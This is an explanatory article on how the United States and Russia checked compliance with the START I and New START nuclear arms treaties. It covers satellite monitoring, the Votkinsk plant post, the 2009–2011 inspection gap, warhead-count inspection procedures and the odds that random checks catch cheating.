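# The retreat from on-site nuclear inspections: New START from 2010 to its expiry in 2026

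## How nuclear arms treaties are checked

New START (the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from February 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last of several treaties under which each country let the other's inspectors onto its missile, submarine and bomber bases. American and Soviet inspectors made the first visits in 1988. Both governments halted inspections in early 2020 because of COVID-19, and the visits never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

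The two governments did most of the checking at a distance, using satellites and the long lists of weapons they sent each other. Inspectors checked on site whether the lists were accurate.

### Why governments want proof

A government that dismantles missiles under a treaty is safer only if its rival does the same. The rival's weapons are on closed military bases, and a rival that secretly kept some it had agreed to dismantle would gain a military advantage.

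The Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress, described three purposes for checks in its December 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Checks should let each side detect a violation in good time. They should also deter violations, since a government that cheats has to pay for hidden buildings and may come to doubt the military value of weapons it must hide. And they should give both governments enough confidence in the treaty, and enough understanding of each other's forces, to keep the treaty going.

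Some nuclear arms treaties have had no provisions for checking compliance. One was the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that only recorded cuts both already planned. Without checks, each government decided for itself which warheads to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

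### What satellites can and cannot count

The United States and Russia watch each other with satellites, radars and other sensors operated from outside the other's territory. Diplomats call these systems national technical means, or NTM. Both countries would run them even without a treaty, because they supply ordinary military intelligence.

National technical means (NTM) work well on large objects that stay in one place or return to the same place. A missile silo is a concrete shaft in the ground with a heavy door. A missile submarine takes years to build and returns to a known port, and bombers park in the open. Given enough satellite passes, analysts can count all of them.

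New START made it easier for each side to monitor the other with national technical means (NTM), such as satellites. Article X of the treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) barred each side from interfering with the other's NTM or hiding weapons in ways that impeded them, though the ordinary covers and shelters at missile bases were exempt. Other rules kept equipment visible to satellites. For example, a country that scrapped a bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail had to leave the pieces in view for 60 days, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary on the treaty.

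Warheads are much harder to count from orbit. A long-range missile carries them at the front, under a nose cone, and the missile is kept in a silo, a sealed canister or a submarine's launch tube. Each warhead sits inside its own re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Some missiles carry one warhead and others can carry several, but satellite images can't show whether a missile has one or a full load.

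During a flight test, a missile transmits data, called telemetry, that the other side can use to work out how many times the missile manoeuvres to release a re-entry vehicle. This indicates the most warheads that type of missile could carry, but not how many are on a particular missile in its silo. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, avoided this problem by counting every missile of a type as carrying the same number of warheads. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which inspectors had to check in person.

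### New START's central limits

The treaty capped three totals for each side. How a missile counts toward them depends on whether it is deployed. A deployed missile is in or on its launcher, while a non-deployed one is in storage, in repair or in transit. The table applies the counting rules to a land-based missile that carries three warheads, first in its silo and then in a depot.

| Central limit | What counted | Missile in its silo | Same missile in a depot |
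|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 deployed warheads | Re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles, plus one warhead for each deployed bomber | 3 | 0 |
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Each deployed missile or bomber | 1 | 0 |
| 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | Each silo, mobile launcher, submarine tube or bomber, loaded or empty | 1 (the silo) | 1 (the empty silo) |

The limit of 800 was meant to prevent a sudden "breakout", in which either side could load stored missiles into hundreds of spare silos in a crisis. The treaty did not cap stored missiles, though each side had to report where they were. It neither limited nor tracked warheads in storage.

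The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, while acknowledging that this was not its actual load. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) notes that a bomber can carry 16 to 20 warheads. The figure of 1,550 was therefore a total under agreed rules, not a count of all usable weapons. Both governments announced that they had met all three limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018.

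### One missile on its way to a depot

Suppose that in 2015 Russia takes that missile out of its silo and sends it to a depot. The Americans already have a record of the missile from the *data exchange*, in which each side gives the other a full declaration of the numbers, types and locations of its weapons every six months. Each missile and bomber has a unique identifier, like a serial number. The declaration also includes the number of warheads on each deployed missile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, describes as a first for an arms control treaty.

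When Russia moves a missile from its silo to a depot, both the missile and the silo become non-deployed, and Russia has five days to report the change in a message called a *notification*. The standard form, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published, has blanks for the type of weapon, the place and its coordinates, the identifier, the new total and the date. Russia sends it through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments maintain for such messages. The move may take no more than 30 days, and Russia must also report the depot's new total. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the treaty's first eleven months.

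American analysts now know which silo and which depot to look for in their satellite images. They may see the silo with its door open or the transporter on the road, or they may see nothing, since satellites do not cover every place at every hour. But if the images showed a missile being moved and Russia had sent no notification, Washington would have reason to ask Russia about it.

An *on-site inspection* is a visit by one side's inspectors, under rights set out in the treaty, to check the other side's paperwork against the items it describes. On a Type Two inspection, which is to a site that has only non-deployed, converted or eliminated items, American inspectors can go to the depot, read the identifiers on the missiles there and look for anything that Russia has not declared. Each side may make up to eight of these a year. On a Type One inspection, which is to a base with deployed weapons,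 they can check what Russia has declared there, including the newly emptied silo, and count the re-entry vehicles on a missile of their choice. Each side may make up to ten of these a year.

If an identifier did not match, the Americans could take the matter to the *Bilateral Consultative Commission* (BCC), where the two sides settled questions about carrying out the treaty. Either side could call a meeting, and according to the U.S. Department of Defense, the commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. The two sides had to resolve disputes by talking, since the commission had no judge. If they disagreed over whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon, for instance, the side that owned it did not have to delay deployment until they reached agreement.

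To cheat with this missile, Russia would have to keep the declaration, the notification, the satellite images and the identifiers consistent for years. The system still had gaps. Russia assigned its own identifiers, and critics told Congressional Research Service analysts or argued in public that the Americans therefore could not be sure each number was unique. An inspector at a declared depot also would not find a missile hidden somewhere else. The response to this second concern, which dates from START I, is that a hidden force is expensive and that a single sighting of a missile outside the declared sites would be enough to raise the alarm.

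Specialists call an unbroken record of this kind *continuity of knowledge*. The record starts from a *baseline*, the last checked account of what the other side has, and each later notification and inspection adds to it. New START needed no initial baseline inspections because the two sides began with the final figures from START I.

Once the missile was out of its silo, its three warheads no longer counted toward the treaty limit, and nobody tracked them. Even for deployed missiles, the five-day rule did not cover a change in the number of warheads. The other side would learn of a change from the next data exchange, or from the briefing its inspectors received when they arrived at the base. Because satellites could not count warheads and notifications came late, the treaty relied most heavily on inspections to check this number.

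### Monitoring, verification and the American test

Everything the Americans have done about the missile so far is monitoring, which means collecting facts. Verification is the next step, judging from those facts whether the other side is complying.

Inspectors can find a discrepancy without knowing whether it is a violation. If they find a missile at a depot whose identifier is missing from the list, a clerk may have made a mistake, or Russia may have built a missile that it never declared. More data may narrow the possibilities without settling the question, and the treaty's wording may also be unclear. The Congressional Research Service therefore calls deciding whether a party has complied "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Political leaders decide whether the discrepancy is a violation, whether it matters and how to respond. They may raise it quietly in the Bilateral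 Consultative Commission, change their own forces or leave the treaty.

No treaty can be verified perfectly, so the United States has asked for "effective verification", meaning that it can be confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and cancel out the threat. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, applied this test to New START in a 2010 letter to senators. He and the top military leadership had concluded that Russia would not be able to achieve "militarily significant cheating" (Associated Press, 2010).

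In the 1970s American officials spoke of "adequate" verification, by which they meant much the same as "effective" verification means today. Ronald Reagan's officials thought that standard too lax. They believed the Soviet Union would break treaty terms even where it gained no military advantage, and they wanted to catch those breaches too, because tolerating them was politically damaging. "Effective" originally referred to this stricter standard, but in practice the difference between the two shrank. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, defended the next treaty before the Senate in 1988 by claiming "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unnoticed.

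The test tolerates small violations but requires that large ones be detected in time to respond. A few extra warheads on one missile would hardly alter a balance of 1,550 warheads on each side, but rapidly loading a large number of stored warheads might, if the United States found out too late. Some critics of the Cold War treaties thought even early detection would not help, because the United States would lack the means or the will to respond. Their objection has some force, because judging a treaty verifiable does not guarantee that anyone will act on the violations found.

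How much checking a treaty needs also depends on what a government fears. In the 1980s American analysts imagined elaborate Soviet schemes for hiding missiles, and negotiators asked for checks that would expose them. By 2010 the Americans had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years and expected Russia's forces to shrink anyway, so they accepted a simpler and cheaper system. Washington judged New START's checks adequate based on its assumptions about Russia at the time.

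### How intrusive a check is

Inspections interrupt work at the base and show foreigners things that the inspected country would rather keep to itself. In the American debate over New START, some people complained that the checks would reveal too little about Russian forces, and others that they would reveal too much about American ones.

Intrusiveness is the amount of access and sensitive information that a checking measure takes from the inspected side. It has four measures:

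- Places opened. New START let inspectors into missile, submarine and air bases and a range of depots and test sites. Test bombers stayed off limits, which is why the treaty capped them at ten. Mobile missiles could roam freely in the field, because a missile that the enemy cannot find is less tempting to attack first.
- Objects shown. An inspector might see a closed canister, a serial number or the front end of a missile. New START's hosts could put a cover over each re-entry vehicle, so that visitors learned how many there were and little else.
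- Notice given. The shorter the warning, the less time the host has to take off extra warheads or tidy away evidence.
- Frequency. Each side had 18 inspections a year at most under New START, far too few to add up the other's warheads, but enough to make any one false declaration a gamble.

Access can grow on one of these measures while shrinking on another, so it may not be clear which of two treaties is more intrusive.

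### Timeline, 1988 to 2026

- 1988: The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed the year before, takes effect, and American and Soviet inspectors begin visiting each other's missile sites.
- December 1994: START I, signed in 1991, takes effect.
- 5 December 2009: START I expires, and its inspections end.
- 5 February 2011: New START takes effect. Inspections begin that April.
- March 2020: Inspections stop because of COVID-19, by mutual agreement according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. In August 2022 Russia blocks inspection visits to its sites, a date recorded in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024).
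- 21 February 2023: Russia announces that it is suspending the treaty.
- 5 February 2026: New START expires, at the end of a five-year extension that the two governments had agreed in February 2021.

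## START I inspections and the gap after they ended in 2009

START I was the most comprehensive system of checks that the United States and Russia ever applied to their long-range nuclear weapons. After it expired in December 2009, neither country could inspect the other's nuclear bases for sixteen months, and the two governments had to negotiate a new agreement before inspections could resume.

START I required elaborate checks because each of its many limits needed its own check. Each side could deploy up to 1,600 missiles and bombers with up to 6,000 warheads. The State Department's *START Treaty* text sets further caps within those totals: 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles and 1,540 on "heavy" missiles such as the Soviet SS-18. The treaty also capped throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry at its front end. Greg Thielmann (2010), in *New START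 Verification*, adds that the negotiators deliberately made some checks overlap, so that each side could still monitor the other if one check failed.

### Warheads counted by missile type

START I credited all missiles of a type with the same number of warheads. For existing types, the two sides listed that number in an agreed database. The SS-18 counted as ten, so the cap of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles allowed 154 SS-18s, half the number the Soviet Union had.

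A new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had tested on it. If a missile released two dummy warheads in a test and simulated releasing four more, it counted as carrying six warheads. A second rule stopped a country from testing a large missile with one warhead and adding more later. For most new types, the count could not be lower than 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. For example, if a missile had a throw-weight of 1,050 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighed 100 kilograms, the formula gave 420 divided by 100, or 4.2, so the missile counted as carrying at least four.

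Both sides needed flight-test data to apply these rules, so each had to broadcast nearly all its missiles' telemetry unencrypted, then hand over the tapes with the information needed to read them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty banned evasions such as encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and capsules that carried the recordings away. Thielmann judged that the tapes mostly confirmed or refined what American radars and infrared sensors had already picked up from offshore.

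Counting warheads by type was simple, but the totals came to differ greatly from the real ones. In the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, the United States reported more than 5,900 warheads. The Pentagon put the number actually deployed at under 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

### Inspections from 1995

The first START I inspectors set out in March 1995. Over 120 days, teams from each side carried out baseline inspections at every site the treaty covered, checking the opening declarations against the weapons there. The former Soviet side had 70 facilities in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the later New START treaty, recalls in her 2010 article *New START* inspectors standing knee-deep in snow while they argued with their Russian escorts over procedure for three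 or four hours at a time.

After that, each side could make 28 short-notice visits a year under three quotas. Other inspections had no fixed quota and followed events such as the opening of a base or the destruction of a missile. The treaty had twelve kinds of inspection, counting the exhibitions at which each side displayed its weapons for measurement.

| START I inspection | How often | What inspectors checked |
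|---|---|---|
| Data update or suspect site | 15 a year | Whether the weapons at a site matched the latest declaration, or whether a listed plant was secretly assembling mobile missiles |
| Re-entry vehicle | 10 a year | Whether a chosen missile carried more warheads than its type was credited with |
| Formerly declared facility | 3 a year | Whether a closed site was still out of use |
| Post-exercise dispersal | After exercises, at up to 40 per cent of the bases involved | Whether mobile missiles had come back to base |
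| New facility and close-out | After a site opened or closed | Whether the site matched its new status |
| Conversion or elimination | As weapons were altered or destroyed | Whether the owner had followed the agreed procedure |

The short-notice visits relied on surprise. A team announced that it was coming but named the site and the type of inspection only after it had landed. The host then had an hour to stop moving missiles, launchers and bombers off the site.

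During a re-entry vehicle inspection, the host could cover the missile's front end as long as inspectors could see that it held no more than the permitted number of warheads. If a missile credited with eight warheads carried four, the inspectors might learn only that it carried no more than eight. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm even this on American submarines, because the US Navy put a single hard cover over the whole front section of its Trident missiles. It raised the issue in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the START I predecessor of New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission.

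Each government also vetted the people the other proposed to send. A side could list up to 400 inspectors, who made short visits, and 300 monitors, who lived beside a missile plant. The host could refuse a monitor for any reason, but an inspector only over a criminal charge, a conviction or an earlier expulsion. Monitors worried counter-intelligence officers more because they stayed longer and moved about more freely, according to the US government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

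*New START and Verification* (2011), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes a November 2009 speech in which Senator Richard Lugar put the number of START inspections at 600. The State Department concluded in 2010 that Russia had stayed within START I's central limits for all fifteen years. But the department's 2005 compliance report had listed long-running disputes, and American officials later attributed most of the treaty's compliance questions to different interpretations of its inspection rules.

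### The American post at Votkinsk

Mobile missiles were the hardest to count, because a missile on a truck can disappear into a forest between satellite passes. The Americans wanted to count them as they left the factory, so they had a post outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow.

The American monitoring post at Votkinsk began under the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. The first 24 American inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988, when Votkinsk was a closed city of 100,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. To make sure that no SS-20 left inside an SS-25's canister, the Americans could X-ray the railcars and have a canister opened eight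 times a year.

START I monitoring began alongside the INF work in January 1995. The two treaties gave different rights: START monitors could not X-ray a canister that held a missile. INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, as recorded in DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that ran the post. From then on the Americans at Votkinsk had only their START rights. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the treaty, prescribes the routine:

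1. At least 30 minutes before anything large enough to hold a missile reached the gate, a Russian escort told the monitors that it was coming and whether it contained one. If it did, the escort gave the number and type in writing.
2. The vehicle stopped at the gate, and the monitors looked inside.
3. If they found a missile in its launch canister, they measured the canister at points the escort chose, compared the result with the declared dimensions for that type and read the serial number. They could not open the canister.
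4. If the escort had declared that there was no missile, the Russian side had to prove it. The escort chose whether the monitors would measure the vehicle, weigh it or look inside. If measuring or weighing did not rule out a missile, the monitors went on to a closer check.
5. Once the monitors had what they needed, the vehicle left.

Trucks using other road exits were quickly measured, and any large enough to carry a missile had to go to the main gate. When a railcar left the plant only to turn round, two monitors stayed with it until it was back inside. The reporter Elaine Grossman described the post in an article that Senator Jon Kyl put into the Congressional Record (*NSWG Travel*, 2009). Up to 30 Americans worked there in shifts around the clock. They controlled traffic with red lights from a Navy-issued trailer and inspected the plant's perimeter twice a day.

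The monitors counted the mobile missiles leaving the plant and recorded each one's type and serial number. Inspectors at a missile base could later use the serial number to identify a missile that had passed through the gate. The monitors could not enter the plant, see missiles built elsewhere, or tell from a sealed canister how many warheads a missile would later carry. A retired nuclear-weapons officer told Grossman that if the Russians wanted to hide something, "they'll go and do it someplace else". That fairly describes the post's limits, though the Russians would have had to hide a second assembly plant from American satellites for years.

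By the 2000s, inspectors had few missiles to count. Russia was adding six or seven a year on average, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens. A former inspector told Grossman that months could go by without a missile to inspect.

The arrangement had also become one-sided. START I gave Russia the right to a similar post at a plant in Promontory, Utah, which assembled the American Peacekeeper missile. Russia never exercised the right, which lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production had ended. Votkinsk was then the only missile plant in either country with foreign monitors at its gate, and the Russians resented this.

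### How the access ended

The checks under START I were due to last fifteen years, and the George W. Bush administration did not want another treaty like it. Bush's officials argued that the Moscow Treaty, which had no checks of its own, could rely on START I's. But those checks were poorly suited to the Moscow Treaty, which limited the warheads actually deployed, because START I inspectors checked missiles against the number of warheads credited to their type. The Moscow Treaty's one limit applied only on 31 December 2012, three years after START I was due to expire, so neither side could violate it before then. In 2003, Senator Jon Kyl praised the Moscow Treaty for being only three pages long and free of "monitoring provisions".

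In November 2008 the Bush administration sent Moscow a proposal for a successor to START I that left out monitoring at Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, then the State Department official in charge of verification, told The Washington Times (2009) that the administration did not intend to limit missiles and bombers and so did not need to count every missile Russia built.

Americans later disagreed about whether the Bush administration had agreed to close the monitoring post at Votkinsk. Obama administration officials told congressional staff that they "got stuck" with an agreement to close it, and the Union of Concerned Scientists also writes that the Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring. DeSutter answered the officials that it was only a proposal, which the new team could have changed. Thielmann dates the agreement to October 2008 but describes it as part of a larger proposal that the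 two sides never concluded or even actively discussed. This looks more like a concession than a binding commitment. The signed documents that the State Department described, which set out how the Americans would finish their work at Votkinsk, date from 20 October 2009, well into Obama's first year.

Russia rebuffed American efforts to reverse the concession and restore the monitoring, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) cited a source close to the talks as saying that Moscow insisted on keeping missile plants out of the new treaty. By the start of December, the Obama administration had stopped seeking an agreement to let the monitors stay.

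START I allowed a five-year extension, which Kyl favoured, but in April 2009 Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, chose to negotiate a replacement. This left eight months before the treaty expired. Kyl pointed out that the Senate had taken 287 days to approve the Moscow Treaty and 429 to approve START I, so a gap was foreseeable even if the negotiators finished on time. He said the failure to plan for one "borders on malpractice".

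In the last weeks, negotiators tried and failed to agree on a legally binding "bridging mechanism" that would preserve some checks. On 4 December the two presidents promised instead to keep working together "in the spirit" of START I. The Washington Times reported the next day that American officials acknowledged this promise was not binding. A Republican aide complained that the administration had started work on the mechanism too late. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association blamed the Bush administration for leaving its successor no head start. Both complaints seem right, judging by the dates.

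The last 20 Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). A source told the Russian newspaper Izvestia that they had already dismantled their equipment and only the housing remained. START I expired the next day.

### Sixteen months without inspections

Gottemoeller wrote that for the first time in more than 20 years, the United States could not carry out nuclear inspections inside Russia, and that its knowledge of Russian forces would "substantially erode over time" without a new treaty. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that without a treaty the United States would have no right to inspect Russia's nuclear forces. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, wanted New START in force as soon as possible.

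The Russians also lost access to American bases, as Kyl noted, and so any chance to settle the question of the Trident covers. In public, though, they talked more about obligations they wanted to drop. They objected to sharing telemetry because they were testing new missiles while the Americans only occasionally tested old ones. In late December Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said Russia wanted data on American missile defences in return for data on its new missiles.

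Some American warnings went too far. A senior Republican aide told The Washington Times that with Votkinsk closed, "Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles". Building even 200 would have taken about 30 years at six or seven a year. It would have taken nearly seven years at 30 a year, the rate that a RIA Novosti commentator said Russia planned for all its strategic forces. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said the Votkinsk post dated from a time when people worried about large stocks of spare missiles and launchers, which had "proven not to be a genuine worry".

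Each side also still had the other's July 2009 declaration and fifteen years of inspection records, which stayed useful as long as the same weapons remained in service. New weapons posed the greater risk. Russia planned to deploy the RS-24, a mobile missile with several warheads, once START I had expired, but it had tested the missile while the treaty was in force, so the Americans had already collected a good deal of data on it. The two countries could tolerate sixteen months without inspections largely because their records were recent and Russian forces were changing slowly.

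Former START I inspectors sat on both negotiating teams for New START and drew on problems that had come up during inspections. The American ones helped rewrite the rules on covers, and New START's separate cover for each re-entry vehicle addressed the Russian complaint about Trident. The negotiators kept the rule that froze movement at a base within an hour of the base being named for inspection. They also extended serial numbers, which START I had required for mobile missiles, to every missile and bomber under the treaty.

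Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 that December, and the Russian parliament followed in January. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, and inspections could begin 60 days later. Of the sixteen-month gap in inspections, about four months went to finishing the negotiations, ten to signing the treaty and bringing it into force, and two to the wait before inspections could start. During those last two months, each side had to exhibit any weapon it had not shown under START I, such as the American B-2A bomber and the Russian RS-24, according to a Defence IQ timeline.

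Inspections resumed quickly once the treaty allowed them. By late December 2011, the United States had made 16 inspections in Russia and Russia had made 17 in the United States, out of a possible 18 each for the year. Inspectors had less than nine months to do this, so the pace was faster than the usual references to the treaty's first eleven months suggest.

New START restored only some of the verification measures that had ended with START I. The Americans never returned to Votkinsk, and Russia now had only to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant. Inspections after mobile-missile exercises did not return either. The two sides resumed sharing telemetry, but much less of it, with each providing data from at most five launches a year. Both governments wanted visits to each other's bases, and these resumed at close to their earlier level. Continuous monitoring of a missile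 plant had come to benefit only the Americans, and once it had lapsed they had nothing comparable to offer Russia for restoring it.

Conditions for resuming inspections were also favourable, unlike in later breaks. START I ended on a date fixed in advance, neither government accused the other of breaching the treaty's central limits, and talks on a successor never stopped.

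## New START inspections: fewer visits, closer warhead counts

The first American team to inspect under New START landed in Russia on 13 April 2011, a week after visits could begin, according to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). American inspectors had fewer visits a year than under START I and no longer monitored a missile plant. But they could now choose a missile and check exactly how many warheads it was carrying at the time, a right no earlier treaty had given them.

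### Counting the warheads on one missile

Type One inspections include a warhead count. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives the procedure for one, such as an American team's visit to a Russian silo base, almost hour by hour.

The United States gives Russia at least 32 hours' notice that a team is coming, without saying where it will go. The team has at most ten inspectors, drawn from a list of up to 300 that Russia has already vetted. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* requires at least two of them to speak Russian and all of them to wear civilian clothes. They fly into one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examine their equipment to make sure it has no use beyond the inspection. The inspectors may not take photographs, but they can have the Russians photograph an object or building if they can't settle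 a question about it.

Within four hours of landing, the team leader gives the escorts a written note naming the base and the type of inspection. Russia then has one hour to freeze the base, which means that no missile, mobile launcher or closed container large enough to hold a missile may leave. Crews may not open silo doors or start fitting or removing re-entry vehicles. At a submarine base, missile submarines must stay within five kilometres of the shore and out of dry dock.

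The escorts also say how many of the base's missiles are there. If fewer than half of its deployed land-based missiles are present, the Americans can choose another base or fly home without using up a visit. They can do the same if fewer than 30 per cent of a submarine base's missiles are present, or fewer than 70 per cent of an air base's bombers.

Russia must get the inspectors to the base within 24 hours of their naming it. There the Russians brief them for up to an hour and state in writing how many warheads the base's deployed missiles carry in total and how many are on each one. Gottemoeller pointed out that START I briefings did not include these numbers. Russia must therefore commit to a figure for every missile before it learns which one the Americans will check.

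The team leader then chooses one silo that holds a missile and, if the base has any, one that Russia has declared empty. The freeze ends for the silos not chosen. The inspectors use a satellite receiver to confirm that the escorts have brought them to the right place. They stand within 50 metres of the silo, watch the door open and keep the rim in view while the Russians work. They can also check any vehicle or container that comes near, in case it holds re-entry vehicles.

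The Russians decide whether to show the missile's front section, which carries the warheads, in the silo or to lift it off and drive it to a building. If they lift it off, a few inspectors each get up to three minutes to look down at the top of the missile and confirm that the whole section is gone. The team follows the vehicle, searches the room before the work starts, and watches or seals every door. The Russians may then remove the nose cone and put covers on the warheads out of the inspectors' sight, since nobody can carry a warhead out past the team.

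Covers may be rigid, soft or a mixture. Inspectors see the covers before installation and can measure those with a fixed shape. The US Navy could keep its one-piece hard cover for Trident missiles, provided it had a separate cone for each re-entry vehicle.

The inspectors then count the warheads. Each inspector may look at the front section for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. If the Russians have declared three warheads, the inspectors should see three covered re-entry vehicles. Afterwards they check the room or vehicle, and the space under the nose cone, for any that the Russians removed.

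The front section may also carry decoys or ballast, which do not count as warheads. A real warhead passed off as ballast would defeat the count, so the team leader can ask for proof that all such objects are non-nuclear. It is for the Russians to satisfy the inspectors, and they may choose to do so with a neutron detector. The two sides go through these steps:

1. They measure the natural background at least 50 metres from any missile. They take readings in pairs, moving if necessary, until the average is 450 counts or fewer.
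2. They use that average to calculate a comparison number.
3. They place the detector between seven centimetres and two metres from a point on the object that the inspectors have chosen, and take two readings.
4. If the average of the two is no higher than the comparison number, the inspection report lists the object as non-nuclear. If it is higher, the report records that.

Neutrons from the real warheads nearby could spoil the reading, so the Russians may put up shields or move the object at least 50 metres away.

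The warhead count has no time limit. The team has up to 24 hours to inspect the rest of the base. It looks into the silo declared empty, reads the identifiers on stored missiles and searches the maintenance facility for anything undeclared. If the silo holds a missile, the inspectors may count its warheads as well. Each side keeps a copy of the final report, and neither may publish what its inspectors saw without the other's consent.

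At an air base the team picks up to three bombers and counts the weapons on them. The expected answer is zero.

### Type Two inspections

Type Two inspections also began with a late naming of the site and a one-hour freeze, but the inspectors did not count warheads. At a depot, repair plant or test range, the inspectors had up to 24 hours to compare the host's list with what was there. They could read the identifier on every stored missile, except any in a test launcher. They could also visit a closed site to check that it had stayed closed.

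Inspectors used some of the eight yearly visits to check that weapons had been scrapped. Twice a year, a country that was destroying solid-fuel missiles or mobile launchers had to collect the remains in one place for the other side to see. Together, the two collections had to include at least half of those it destroyed that year.

Critics thought inspecting the debris was a poor substitute for watching the work. In *New START: Potemkin Village Verification*, the conservative Heritage Foundation's New START Working Group (2010) complained that inspectors had attended the final stages of a mobile missile's destruction under START I, and warned that Russia could now show the same debris twice. Reusing missile debris would have been hard, because the owner had to report the identifier of each scrapped missile and inspectors could read it on the remains. The warning was more reasonable for mobile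 launchers, which bore only a copy of the number of the missile they carried.

### Where New START asked for less, and where for more

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |
| Sites open to inspection on the Soviet or Russian side | About 70 | 35 |
| Time to bring inspectors to a named site | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Plant monitoring | Permanent American post at Votkinsk | None; 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the plant |
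| Telemetry | From nearly every flight test | From at most five launches a year, chosen by the side that did the testing |
| Mobile missiles | Based in areas of up to 5 square kilometres; inspections after exercises; separate caps on warheads and on stored missiles | No size limit on basing areas; ordinary base inspections only; no separate caps |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile land-based missiles | Every missile and bomber |
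| Warhead counting | Number assigned to the missile's type; inspectors checked that a missile carried no more | Number declared for each missile; inspectors checked the actual load |

New START reduced the number of inspections from 28 to 18, but it reduced what they covered by less. Under START I, a team had to make two visits, under separate quotas, to check both a base's declared weapons and the warheads on a missile. One Type One inspection under New START covered both. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore counted the ten Type One inspections twice and added the eight Type Two inspections, for a total of 28.

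This calculation slightly favors New START. START I's 28 did not include visits to see weapons destroyed or to check mobile missiles after exercises, whereas under New START, visits to see destroyed weapons counted toward the eight Type Two inspections. The number of warhead counts also did not increase. START I had allowed ten a year, all of them on missiles, while New START's ten Type One inspections had to cover air bases too.

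Supporters also said that inspectors would reach a larger share of Russia's sites each year. With 70 sites and 28 inspections, START I allowed 0.4 visits per site, and New START allowed about 0.5. The Congressional Research Service counts 60 sites under START I and 34 under New START, for ratios of 0.47 and 0.53. The START I counts may differ because the figure of 70 includes sites outside Russia. The share rose on both sets of figures, but only slightly on the second.

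New START opened fewer places to inspection, gave the host longer to prepare and allowed fewer visits, but it required the host to reveal more about each missile. Russia now had to declare the number of warheads on every deployed missile, repeat the number at the base and show that it was correct for whichever missile the Americans picked.

Both countries had practical reasons to want closer warhead counts. Thielmann noted that the United States apparently planned to put different warhead loads on missiles of the same type in different submarines. Russia was especially keen to check the Trident, because the Americans could easily put more warheads back on it.

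Thielmann called the new inspections "the most intrusive ever negotiated for active nuclear forces". This is true of warhead counting but overstated for the whole verification system, since START I had also given each side the other's flight-test data and allowed a permanent monitoring post outside a working missile plant at Votkinsk.

### What ten random checks can catch

The Congressional Research Service explained that the ten yearly warhead counts are meant to deter cheating, not to add up Russia's warheads. A simple calculation can roughly estimate how likely they are to expose a missile with more warheads than declared.

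Suppose Russia has 300 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 30 of them. An inspector who picks a missile at random has a 90 per cent chance of getting an honest one. The chance of getting ten honest ones in ten separate picks is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The chance of catching at least one overloaded missile in a year is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent.

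If the inspectors never pick the same missile twice, the figure rises slightly, to 66 per cent. It depends heavily on how many missiles Russia has overloaded:

| Overloaded missiles out of 300 | Chance of catching one in a year (10 checks) | Chance over two years (20 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 18% |
| 15 | 40% | 64% |
| 30 | 65% | 88% |
| 60 | 89% | 99% |

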